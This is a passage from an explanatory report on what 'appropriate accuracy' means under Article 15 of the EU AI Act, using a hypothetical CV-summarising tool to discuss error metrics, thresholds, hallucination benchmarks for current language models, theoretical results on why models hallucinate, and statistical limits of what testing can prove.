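The developer sets β, and higher values give more weight to recall. With β = 1, the second melanoma program scores 0.11, and with β = 2 the same program scores 0.23. Someone who sees only the final number can't tell whether missed cancers or false alarms lowered it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore see advantages in reporting metrics separately, particularly for regulators and deployers. The developer then needs a threshold for each metric, and setting those thresholds also requires a value judgement.

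The third choice is the test data, which should resemble the people and images the system will be used on, because melanoma looks different in different populations. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of, say, men and women the same in the training and test data. Stratifying by several characteristics at once requires a very large dataset, and doing it imperfectly can hide poor performance on subgroups such as Black women. The developer also has to estimate how uncertain the measured score is.

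The fourth choice is the threshold. Once the developer has a score, someone has to decide how much harm from the remaining errors is tolerable.

### The same choices for generated text

A biopsy can show whether a program's melanoma diagnosis was right, but a CV summary has no single correct version, because two good recruiters would write different summaries and both could be accurate. The lack of a single right answer makes each of the four choices harder.

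The company first has to decide what to count. Suppose that each summary contains 20 statements and that 1% of all statements have no support in the CV. If the errors are independent, about 18% of summaries (1 − 0.99²⁰) contain at least one error, or roughly 15 summaries for eighty applicants. From the same test, the company could report that 99% of statements are correct or that 82% of summaries are free of errors. The second figure is more useful to a recruiter, who makes decisions about whole applicants.

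Counting false statements also misses omissions. A summary might correctly report that an applicant left her last job after four months but omit that it was a four-month contract. Every statement in it would be true, but it would still mislead a recruiter. Schnurr mentions completeness as one possible dimension of accuracy under the Commission's broad definition, and Li and colleagues list oversimplification as a type of hallucination, alongside invented facts and sources.

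Adapted versions of precision and recall can cover both problems. Precision is the share of statements in the summary that the CV supports, and recall is the share of relevant facts in the CV that the summary includes. A summary that gives only the applicant's name has perfect precision but is useless. To measure recall, however, someone has to list the relevant facts in each test CV, and relevance depends on the job. A voluntary post as a treasurer may matter for one vacancy but not for another.

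Balancing omissions against false statements also means deciding who bears the errors. A longer summary omits less but contains more statements that could be false. An omission from a CV summary usually hurts that applicant, while an invented qualification helps them at the expense of the others. A single "quality score" would hide this trade-off from the bank.

Testing the tool on tidy CVs from one country would reveal little about how it handles applicants with foreign degrees, career breaks or scanned documents. Developers of melanoma software sometimes put all of a patient's images in either the training data or the test data, so that the test shows how the software handles new patients. The CV company could similarly test its tool on job advertisements from employers whose documents it didn't use in development. The company also needs people, or another model, to judge whether the CV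 supports each statement. Reasonable judges will differ on whether "coordinated five colleagues" supports "led a team of five".

Frohnapfel and colleagues would have the company also look at individual applicants. Developers can usually build many models that have about the same overall accuracy but disagree about particular people. The proposed conflict ratio is the share of these models that disagree with the majority about one person. It is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly, in which case the decision about that person depends on which model the company happened to choose. Frohnapfel and colleagues base the proposal on the words "specific persons" in Annex IV.

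Those words may refer only to kinds of people rather than individuals. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the Act doesn't explain how to select individuals, and that a provider may never see the people whom a deployer will assess. Their method also requires the developer to retrain the model many times. A company that rents a language model usually can't do that, although it could vary its own instructions to the model and see whose ranking changes. Agreement between the versions doesn't prove that they are right, because they may all misread the same date in the same way.

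### What should an appropriate level be compared with?

The fourth choice, the threshold, corresponds most directly to the word "appropriate". Schnurr proposes a general minimum based on the alternatives commonly available for the same task. A high-risk system should be at least as accurate as the average person who does the task, or as an existing non-AI system if one is in common use and does better than people. Other AI systems would raise the minimum only once their accuracy has held for a reasonable time and is no longer exceptional. A provider whose system falls short could still sell it by proving that its benefits to society outweigh its risks.

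The treatment of other AI systems is close to the Commission's own definition. In the standardisation request, "state of the art" means a developed stage of technical capability that rests on consolidated findings and counts as good practice. It does not have to include the latest experimental research. The software company would therefore not have to switch to a new language model each time a better one appeared, though it couldn't stay with an old one for ever. (Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, in a project that had support from Amazon and Microsoft, among others. A rule that gives providers time to catch up suits such companies, but it follows fairly naturally from the words "generally acknowledged".)

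Schnurr doesn't adopt the argument that AI systems could be required to be more accurate than the average person to make up for the extra risks they can bring, such as being hard to understand. Schnurr's reasons are that such different risks and benefits don't simply cancel out, and that the recital refers to the state of the art, not to an improvement on it.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest a more flexible threshold that depends on what the system replaces. A melanoma detector that takes over check-ups from dermatologists should perform better than dermatologists. One that only supplements visits to a general practitioner, or that sorts patients so that specialists see urgent cases first, might need a lower score. They also ask whether the system should be compared with an average person or the best one, and whether it must do better on every metric.

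A recruiter who has a summary may never open the CV, so in practice the summary replaces the recruiter's first reading. The natural comparison is therefore with recruiters who read CVs themselves. Few banks will know how often recruiters misread CVs, so the software company would have to give the same CVs to recruiters and to the tool and count each one's errors.

Even if the CV tool and a recruiter had the same error rate, the tool's errors could do more harm. A tired recruiter is more likely to overlook a certificate than to invent one, but a language model can do either. A recruiter's habits affect only one bank's applicants, while a tool with a systematic fault can misread the same person's foreign degree at every bank that buys it. The average recruiter's accuracy is therefore a sensible minimum for the tool, but too low a standard if the tool's errors are more harmful or repeat across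 employers.

For tasks where nobody can measure accuracy by accepted criteria, or where no earlier procedure exists, Schnurr suggests instead that the system should be accurate enough to avoid causing risks to its intended users or a subgroup of them. This standard might suit the draft reasons for rejection, which have no agreed metric, but the CV tool's users are recruiters, and the people at risk are applicants. The standard would have to cover everyone the output affects.

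### The benchmarks that Article 15(2) promises

Shared benchmarks would make these comparisons easier. Under Article 15(2), the Commission, in cooperation with organisations such as metrology (measurement science) authorities, must "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. This duty is weak because the Commission doesn't have to produce anything itself and has no deadline. It also concerns how to measure accuracy and robustness, so a benchmark could give every CV tool a comparable score without establishing which score is enough.

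Recital 74 refers in this context to EU law on measuring instruments, such as weighing scales. An inspector can test a scale by putting a known weight on it. The nearest equivalent for CV summaries would be a public set of CVs with agreed lists of the facts a summary should contain. Someone would have to write those lists for many kinds of job.

In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reported that no benchmarks had been adopted to clarify what level of accuracy is appropriate, and that it was uncertain whether anyone was developing them or what form they would take. A 2022 international specification, ISO/IEC TS 4213, describes how to assess systems that sort cases into classes, and according to Frohnapfel and colleagues a newer version will replace it. The software company could use such a method if its tool sorted applicants into "invite" and "reject", but the method would not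 help much with errors in a summary. The European standard on accuracy is a separate project and is still unfinished.

### A legal duty to tell the truth

The Act protects truth only through a system's task. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) propose a more direct rule. They want the companies behind language models to have a legal duty to reduce "careless speech", by which they mean plausible, confident text that contains factual inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They worry less about obvious inventions than about subtle errors and oversimplifications, which can convince experts as well as lay people.

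In their view, language models tell the truth only incidentally. Developers train them to predict likely text and then adjust them using human ratings, which tend to reward answers that sound assertive or agree with the reader. The harm builds up slowly across science, education and public debate, often without an identifiable victim. Laws on defamation, data protection and product safety are poorly suited to such harm.

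Wachter and colleagues then look for an existing duty in European law and find only narrow ones, such as those for journalists, advertisers, researchers and archives. The European Court of Human Rights has held that people have no right to protection from false content, and it doesn't see itself as an arbiter of historical truth. Wachter and colleagues regard a German case as the most promising precedent, in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. They also note that EU courts have accepted public-interest limits on business freedom, including a ban on marketing wine as "easily digestible".

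The new duty would apply to providers of general-purpose models and of commercial applications derived from them. They would have to align their products with "ground truth", meaning reliable reference information, and draw on more varied and representative sources. Open and democratic processes would guide these efforts. In the University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the paper, Wachter says that current incentives favour limiting liability and maximising profit "rather than making the technology more truthful".

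Such a duty would cover uses that Article 15 does not, such as a general chatbot that gives health advice but is not a high-risk system. It would also cover the draft reasons for rejection, however the software company described their purpose. And it would apply directly to the model developer, whereas Article 15 applies only to the provider of the high-risk system.

One difficulty with the duty is who would decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues accept that "ground truth" oversimplifies a contested idea, and that eliminating false output would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of knowledge to check it against. This is hardly a problem for the CV summary, which can be checked against the CV, but it is a much greater one for questions of history, politics or unsettled science. The duty would therefore be easiest to apply to tasks based on a given document, where Article 15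 already works reasonably well for high-risk systems, and hardest to apply to the open questions that motivated it.

A state that punished companies for untrue text might also restrict legitimate disagreement. Wachter and colleagues partly address this risk by emphasizing varied sources and democratic procedures, which don't require an official list of truths but do make the duty vaguer. They also acknowledge that a truth duty could interfere with the freedom to work and to do business, and that any limit on these freedoms must be proportionate. They describe the harms of careless speech as hard to quantify. A regulator would face the same problems of metrics, balancing, test data and thresholds as under Article 15, without a defined task to narrow them.

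Li and colleagues raise a different concern, which they call the "accuracy paradox". The fewer mistakes a model makes, the more people trust it and the less they check, so the errors that remain can do more damage. They don't oppose making models more accurate, but they also want safeguards for users' judgement. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure the size of the effect. The concern is a stronger objection to a simple target for the share of true statements than to the proposal of Wachter and colleagues, who also want more varied sources. If the software company tells the bank that 99% of the statements in its summaries are correct, a recruiter has less reason to check them against the CVs and catch the remaining errors.

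## How often do current models make factual errors, and can the rate be brought to zero?

The 99% in that example was invented. In published tests, language models' error rates range from zero to more than 70%, and the same model can do very well on one test and badly on another. The result depends on what the testers ask, whether the model may search the web, and whether it may decline to answer.

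The error rate also depends on where the model gets its facts. It can recall them from training, look them up on the web, or take them from a document that comes with the question. The CV tool should take almost everything in a summary from the CV, but most results for the newest models concern recall from training.

### Recall from memory

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, had run its recall test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, on 86 models by October 2026. The test has 3,000 questions on subjects such as business, law, health, science and software engineering. The model must write its own answer or decline to answer.

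The company publishes three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score, from −100 to 100, rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. The hallucination rate has a less obvious definition:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), when GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time and otherwise declined or got the answer partly right. The rate for GPT-6.2 Sol was 55%. Both are OpenAI models from November 2026, tested at their highest effort settings. These rates exclude questions the models answered correctly, so they are not the share of all answers that were false. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions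 correctly than Astra.

The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is more useful to a buyer. The table shows this share, calculated from published scores, for two models on a leaderboard that seems to predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2. The results are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
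| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. Which is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a missing one. In the net score, each wrong answer cancels one right answer. If each wrong answer instead subtracted three points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable 5.1 would lead.

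Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 4%. Carbon had 11%, and Cohere's Command A+ had 14%. A low rate alone is weak evidence that a model is good, since a model that declined to answer every question would have a rate of zero.

A provider might prefer an open-weight model, which it can run on its own servers. The best such model in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12 points behind the leader on the general index from Artificial Analysis (2026). But hallucination makes up only 5% of that index, so the gap is weak evidence of how often an open-weight model hallucinates.

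A newer version of a model may also guess more. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, on an older set of questions. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the net score stayed level. The company also changed the questions for version 1.1 of the benchmark, removing those that had become too easy, adding new ones and revising those that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models' net scores fell as a result, although the models were no worse.

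Instructions can greatly change how often a model declines to answer. In *SimpleQA Verified*, the research group Epoch AI puts 1,000 short factual questions compiled by Google to each model, and another model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. With no further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding a prompt that starts "This is a guessing game, not a test" and promises no penalty for mistakes. Across the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

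Epoch AI reports the share of questions a model answers correctly. Its prompt encourages guessing, which makes sense for measuring knowledge because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. But the resulting score is a poor guide to how a product performs when its instructions discourage guessing. The questions are also harder than average, because their compilers chose many of them to be difficult for earlier models. And Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct saw the test data in training.

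At the other extreme, some models have made no errors on a narrow subject. Monperrus (2026), a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, asked 29 models about his own life, where he could recognise every mistake. Several made none, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test covered only one person's biography, and the same models could still make errors about other people.

### Easy questions, asked many times

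Tests made of hard questions exaggerate how often a model fails at ordinary work. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a test of easy questions that includes simple arithmetic, reading comprehension and logic puzzles. The testers put each question to a model repeatedly and give credit only if it is right every time (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

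GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. When one correct answer in several tries was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%. So the best models can solve nearly all of these questions, but even Astra gets about one in thirteen wrong some of the time.

The failure rate for a single answer is lower than one in thirteen. For example, if the testers asked each question ten times and all the questions were equally hard, an error rate of 0.8% per answer would produce Astra's score. Even that rate would matter for the CV tool, because the bank may process thousands of applications. A test that runs each CV once would also miss some errors, because the tool could summarize the same CV correctly on one run and incorrectly on another.

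### Answers with web search

Searching the web helps, but the size of the improvement varies. Google DeepMind (2025) publishes the FACTS suite, four sets of questions that test memory, search, the use of a supplied document and the understanding of images. The memory questions are trivia that the model must answer without tools. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first on both the memory questions (78.9%) and the search questions (85.6%). The two sets contain different questions, so the gap between these scores doesn't directly measure the effect of search.

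Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *HALLUHARD* by running models on the same questions with and without search. They wrote 950 opening questions about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model, playing the user, asked two follow-up questions each time. The model under test had to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge then searched the web for evidence and checked whether the sources supported the claims, reading their full text where it could.

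In the benchmark described in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, hallucinating in about 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38.2% with search. Both models are about a year old, and current ones may do better. The questions are hard by design, and later answers can build on earlier mistakes. Still, search only halved Claude's rate, because a model can find a real source and misreport what it contains, just as it can misreport a CV.

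### Faithfulness to a supplied document

When Google launched the FACTS benchmark suite in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored lower with a supplied document (69%) than from memory (76%), even though a document should make the task easier because the model doesn't have to remember anything. It scored 84% with search and 46% on images. Grading explains some of the low document score, because answers based on a document tend to be long, and a single unsupported claim can fail the whole answer. But the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on the same document questions, at 74%, despite being far behind on search. A software company that switches to a generally better model therefore can't assume that its summaries will become more faithful.

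Test documents can also become too easy. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often they add unsupported statements to summaries, replaced its original set because the leading models all had similar scores near the top. A near-perfect score on short, tidy articles is weak evidence that a model will accurately summarize a twelve-page academic CV with two overlapping jobs.

A legal test has a grading rule that would suit the CV tool. In Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, models carry out 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Three judges grade the work against a list of criteria and check it against the source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. If a provider graded CV summaries this way, a summary that invented a degree would get no credit, however well written it was.

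In medicine, Lu, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark from doctor–patient style dialogues and clinical case reports, and included material meant to provoke errors. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the error rate will be higher than in ordinary use. None of these tests uses CVs.

Omissions are harder to count than false statements, and they can also get worse from one version to the next. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a test about software code, and Artificial Analysis traced the drop to answers that left out key facts.

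### One model, several rates

The next table sets some of these results side by side. All are failure rates, though the testers define failure differently.

| Model | Test | What counts as failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Humanity's First Exam | An easy question with at least one wrong answer | 7.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | A wrong answer, among questions not answered correctly | 59% |
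| Gemini 3.1 Pro | FACTS, search | An answer not graded correct | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | FACTS, memory | An answer not graded correct | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | HalluHard, with search | Unsupported claims | about 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | HalluHard, without search | Unsupported claims | about 60% |

Part of the spread comes from these definitions, so Astra isn't necessarily eight times less reliable on one test than on the other. But the effect was still large when testers changed only one thing. Turning off search doubled Opus 4.5's rate, and adding one instruction almost stopped models from declining to answer.

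So a language model has no single error rate that a certificate could state. The CV tool could in principle have one, because it has one task, fixed instructions and a known kind of document, but the software company would have to measure it on CVs. Benchmark scores can help the company choose between models, but it can't copy them into its instructions for use as the tool's expected accuracy.

### Why models state falsehoods

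Errors in the training data cause some factual errors, but models would make factual errors even if the data had none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this by comparing the task of writing a true statement with that of judging whether a given statement is true.

Take all the plausible statements on a subject and divide them into valid statements, V, and errors, E. Then make a test in which half the items are valid statements, as common as they are in the training data, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can sort them. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The following then holds:

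error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their actual share in the source of the training data.

In the proof, the model can missort a statement by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid statement. If it accepts an error, it gives that error a fairly high probability and so will sometimes write it. If it rejects valid statements, it gives too little probability to statements that are common in the data. Its probabilities add up to one, so other statements must receive the missing probability. If the model is well calibrated, the accepted statements can't receive it, and there are too few valid statements to absorb much of it below the acceptance threshold. Most of it therefore goes to errors.

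A person's birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a model makes errors on 10% of birthday statements when sorting them into right and wrong, it will write a wrong birthday at least 20% of the time, minus 0.3 percentage points for the ratio of right to wrong dates (|V|/|E|) and minus δ, which measures the model's miscalibration. The factor of two means that writing a correct statement is harder than judging whether one is correct.

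The result holds however the model works internally, including for models that search or reason before they answer, but it depends on calibration. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, pushes δ towards zero, but the further training that makes the model a useful assistant can increase it. The guaranteed minimum error rate for a finished chatbot may therefore be much lower, or zero.

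### Facts seen only once

How hard the sorting is depends on the kind of fact. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already found a more specific minimum:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms

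The argument rests on an estimate by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Suppose someone reads a large pile of documents, each giving one person's birthday, and a fifth of the documents are about people who appear nowhere else in the pile. The next document then has about a one-in-five chance of being about somebody new. A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for birthdays it has never seen. Because it can't know those birthdays, nearly all of that probability falls on wrong dates. The small correction terms in this result shrink as the training data grows and as plausible falsehoods come to outnumber the facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions. They also report that three popular models gave answers about Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none got the title or the year right.

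*Innovation* (2026), which builds on the 2024 result, points out that a "fact" in that result is any statement that could appear in the kind of documents the model learns from. A model that learned only from Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it wrote something that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if it was true. The 2024 result also concerns text that a model writes without being given a question or a document.

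For that reason, the result sets no minimum error rate for most of what the CV tool writes. The model can take the applicant's employment dates from the CV, even though it never saw them in training. The result matters where the tool has to add something from memory. A recruiter may want to know whether a diploma from a small foreign college counts as a bachelor's degree, or what a company that closed in 2009 used to do, and such facts may appear only once in the training data, if at all. The software company could remove much of this risk by telling the tool to report the diploma as written and let the recruiter judge whether it is equivalent to a bachelor's degree.

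The comparison between sorting and writing still applies to the summaries. Checking whether a CV gives 2019 as a starting date is easy, so the theory gives no reason to expect many errors there. Judging whether "coordinated five colleagues" means "led a team" is harder, so a model is more likely to get it wrong.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Further training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. Developers who want to do well on such benchmarks will end up with models that guess.

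Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t with the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model then gains by answering only if its chance of being right is above t. A wrong answer loses three points at a threshold of 75% and nine points at 90%.

AA-Omniscience's net score deducts one point for a mistake, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. That threshold is reasonable for a quiz, but a recruiter would hardly want a summary to include a qualification to which the tool assigned a 51% probability. The software company can set a stricter threshold for its own tests, and would have to choose it by weighing the harm of omitting a real qualification against the harm of including an invented one.

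Hallucination rates range from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which supports the view that developers can change how much their models guess. It doesn't prove that grading causes the guessing. Developers may also want their models to answer because users find refusals annoying, and better benchmarks wouldn't remove that motive.

### Can the rate be zero?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that no language model can be right about everything. It defines hallucination as any difference between a model's output and a "ground truth", a function that assigns the correct output to every input. The model and the ground truth must both be computable, meaning a computer program could produce their outputs.

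The proof uses diagonalisation, which starts with a list of all the models and a list of all the possible inputs. The correct output for the first input is defined as something other than the first model's output, the correct output for the second input as something other than the second model's output, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one input. If each correct output is instead defined to differ from the outputs of all the models up to that point on the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many inputs. More data or a better design doesn't help, because the improved model is on the list too.

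Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, concludes from this that a model can't eliminate hallucination on its own, for instance by reasoning step by step, and that retrieval systems and human intervention are indispensable. This advice is sensible for other reasons, but the proof supports it less than it seems to. The ground truth in the proof is a function constructed so that every model on the list gets something wrong, and nobody has shown that the content of CVs resembles such a function.

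The proof also doesn't establish how often errors occur. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but argue that it can't explain the problems people have with language models in practice. A model can be wrong about infinitely many inputs that together almost never come up. They argue that enough good training data can make the probability of an error negligible. The bank's recruiters, however, need to know whether it is negligible for this tool, and they can't learn that from a theorem about ideal training data.

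Kalai, Nachum and colleagues object more directly that a model can abstain. A program that answered only from a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never state a falsehood. This is compatible with the proof by Xu and colleagues, because they count "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the ground truth contains an answer. The term usually means a false or unsupported statement, which wouldn't include "I don't know". Both groups therefore agree that no model can answer every question correctly, but disagree about whether a refusal is an error.

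A system with a narrow purpose can refuse to answer with less loss of usefulness than a general chatbot, which people expect to answer almost anything. The CV tool, for example, could show an employment date only if ordinary software finds the same date in the file, and otherwise refer the recruiter to the file. That would rule out invented dates, although the tool could still attach a real date to the wrong job.

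Narrow systems also meet unexpected inputs. The title of *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) refers to an open world, in which nobody can list in advance everything a system will encounter. This is true even of CVs, which can contain new job titles, new qualifications and untested layouts. The tool could refuse whatever looks unfamiliar, but the recruiter would then have to read those CVs herself. If it failed to give a full answer as often as Gemini 4 Carbon did on AA-Omniscience, she would have to read about thirty of her eighty CVs.

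## What can testing prove about the error rate of a system in use?

The software company can't copy an error rate from a benchmark, so it has to test its tool on CVs. It can only test CVs it already has, but its declaration also covers those that the bank's applicants haven't sent yet. A random sample can support a claim about unseen CVs, but usually a weaker one than the raw result suggests.

### A test with no errors

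Suppose the company runs the tool on 1,000 randomly chosen CVs, and the people who check the summaries find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If the tool makes an error in a share p of its summaries, and the cases are independent, the chance of n clean summaries in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company can work out at which p this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

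The 95% upper confidence bound is the error rate above which a test would find no errors less than 5% of the time. For 1,000 error-free summaries, the bound is 0.3%. To lower it to 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 error-free summaries, which would take 500 hours to check at ten minutes each.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same rule to eight public sets of prompts that test whether a model produces harmful output. A model that does so 0.1% of the time has a 73% chance of passing a 313-prompt test without a single harmful output. Getting this chance of "false certification" below 5% takes more than 2,995 prompts, and the largest set has 2,100. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes only 299 prompts, and seven of the eight sets are big enough for that.

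A small software firm can therefore afford to show that fewer than one summary in a hundred contains an error. Showing that fewer than one in a thousand does is expensive, and showing fewer than one in 100,000 would take 300,000 error-free summaries.

The company also has to decide how many CVs to test before it starts, and keep a record of failed tests. A tool with a true error rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-CV test. If the company tries 14 versions with that error rate, each on fresh CVs, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. An assessor who sees only the successful report can't tell that the company tried other versions.

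### When the test finds errors

If 20 of the 1,000 summaries contain an error, the observed rate is 2%, and the two-sided 95% interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of tests. An assessor who only wants to know how high the error rate might be would use the one-sided upper bound, about 2.9%.

To show an error rate below 0.1%, the company needs to test about 3,000 CVs if the system makes no errors, and about 4,700 if it makes one.

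Comparing only the observed error rate with a threshold can mislead. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system with an estimated risk score of 0.18, which an organisation accepts because its threshold is 0.25. The same reasoning would be unsafe if the score were an error rate. Nine errors in 50 cases is also 18%, but the upper bound is about 29%, which is above the threshold.

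The Act doesn't specify which figure to compare with the threshold. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gil Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the Commission's guidelines give a method for calculating risk. It warns of "risk hacking", in which providers choose the interpretation that suits them. A provider that treats an unobserved error as having probability zero has a reason to test as little as possible. Using the upper bound removes that incentive because a smaller test produces a higher bound, which is still nearly 10% after 30 summaries without an error.

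### What counts as one case

An error rate can be measured per claim, per summary or per year of work. If a summary makes 20 claims and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, about 18% of such summaries will contain an error. To reduce that to 1%, each claim would have to be right 99.95% of the time.

Errors in the same summary are seldom independent, though. If the tool misreads a scanned page, it may get every date on that page wrong. If 1% of claims are false, the share of summaries with an error could be as low as 1%, if all the false claims fall in the same summaries, or as high as 20%, if no summary has more than one. The company therefore has to count the summaries that contain an error directly.

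Clustering also makes a test look bigger than it is. If the company checks 150 summaries with 20 claims each, it can't apply the 3/n rule as if it had 3,000 independent cases. Even a correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same summary makes the 3,000 claims about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. Similarly, eighty CVs written from the same university template can't be treated as 80 independent cases.

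Gil Gasiola and colleagues point out that the chance of harm from a single interaction may be small while the chance of harm from at least one interaction over a year is large. At an error rate of 0.1% per summary, a bank with 10,000 applications a year should expect about ten faulty summaries and is almost certain to have at least one. They recommend estimating risk under several interpretations, so the company could report both the per-interaction and the annual risk.

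### A different mix of CVs

All these bounds assume that the test CVs resemble the ones the tool will meet. Suppose 5% of the test CVs are of a difficult kind, such as scanned documents with foreign degrees, and the tool makes an error in 20% of them. It makes an error in 1% of the rest. The overall rate is:

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%

If the bank then opens an international graduate scheme and the share of difficult CVs rises to 25%, the rate becomes:

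0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 1% = 5.75%

The tool hasn't changed, and it handles each kind of CV as well as before. But the bank now sees almost three times as many errors as the instructions for use led it to expect. A larger test wouldn't have helped, because it would only have measured the 1.95% more precisely.

The company can reduce this problem by reporting an error rate for each kind of CV, so that the bank can recalculate the overall rate for its own mix of CVs. That requires enough test cases of each kind. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 50 difficult CVs, and ten errors among them would give an interval from 10% to 34%. The company would do better to collect several hundred difficult CVs on purpose and weight the results afterwards.

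Weighting doesn't help with kinds of CV that nobody tested. The error rate for each kind can also change over time, for instance when applicants start writing their CVs with a new AI tool. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* lists such assumptions of independence and stability, along with bias in the data, as weak points of statistical arguments for safety.

### What an average hides about one applicant

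An applicant with a scanned CV and a foreign degree faces a 20% chance of an error, whatever the system's average error rate is. Often nobody knows in advance which cases are difficult. Frohnapfel and colleagues identify them by looking for disagreement between similarly accurate models, which is the idea behind their conflict ratio.

One experiment used artificial data in which half the cases were easy and the other half could not be classified better than by a coin toss. The best model was right about 78% of the time, but that average did not apply to any individual case, since each was either nearly certain or a coin toss. When 10,000 models were trained on the same sample, they tended to make the same guesses, so most of the disagreement stayed hidden. Most of it became visible with 200 models, each trained on a different random selection from the sample.

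The same method showed how common such disagreement can be in real data. On a dataset of US criminal defendants, 500 decision trees gave conflicting predictions for 48% of the people. A complete search found over two million similarly accurate trees, which gave conflicting predictions for 52%. These figures count a person even if only one model differs from the rest, so Frohnapfel and colleagues also report δ-ambiguity, the share of people for whom the minority prediction comes from more than a chosen fraction δ of the models.

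They recommend that providers give deployers a way to check the disagreement for each person, and that deployers don't rely on the system alone when the disagreement is high. The Act doesn't require this of deployers. The experiments used decision trees to sort people into two classes, so they don't show how often language models would disagree about a CV summary. A software company that wants a similar check could add a language model from another developer, which is less likely to share the first model's mistakes than a second copy of that model with new instructions.

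### Mistakes by the grader

Checking 3,000 summaries by hand is slow, so many companies have another language model do the grading. That grader misses some errors and raises false alarms about some correct summaries. If it catches a share s of the real errors and wrongly flags a share f of the correct summaries, the company can estimate the true rate from the observed one:

true error rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

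*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this correction, which comes from a 1978 method for medical screening tests. The table applies it to a grader that flags 2% of the CV summaries and catches 80% of real errors.

| Correct summaries wrongly flagged | Estimated true error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 0% |

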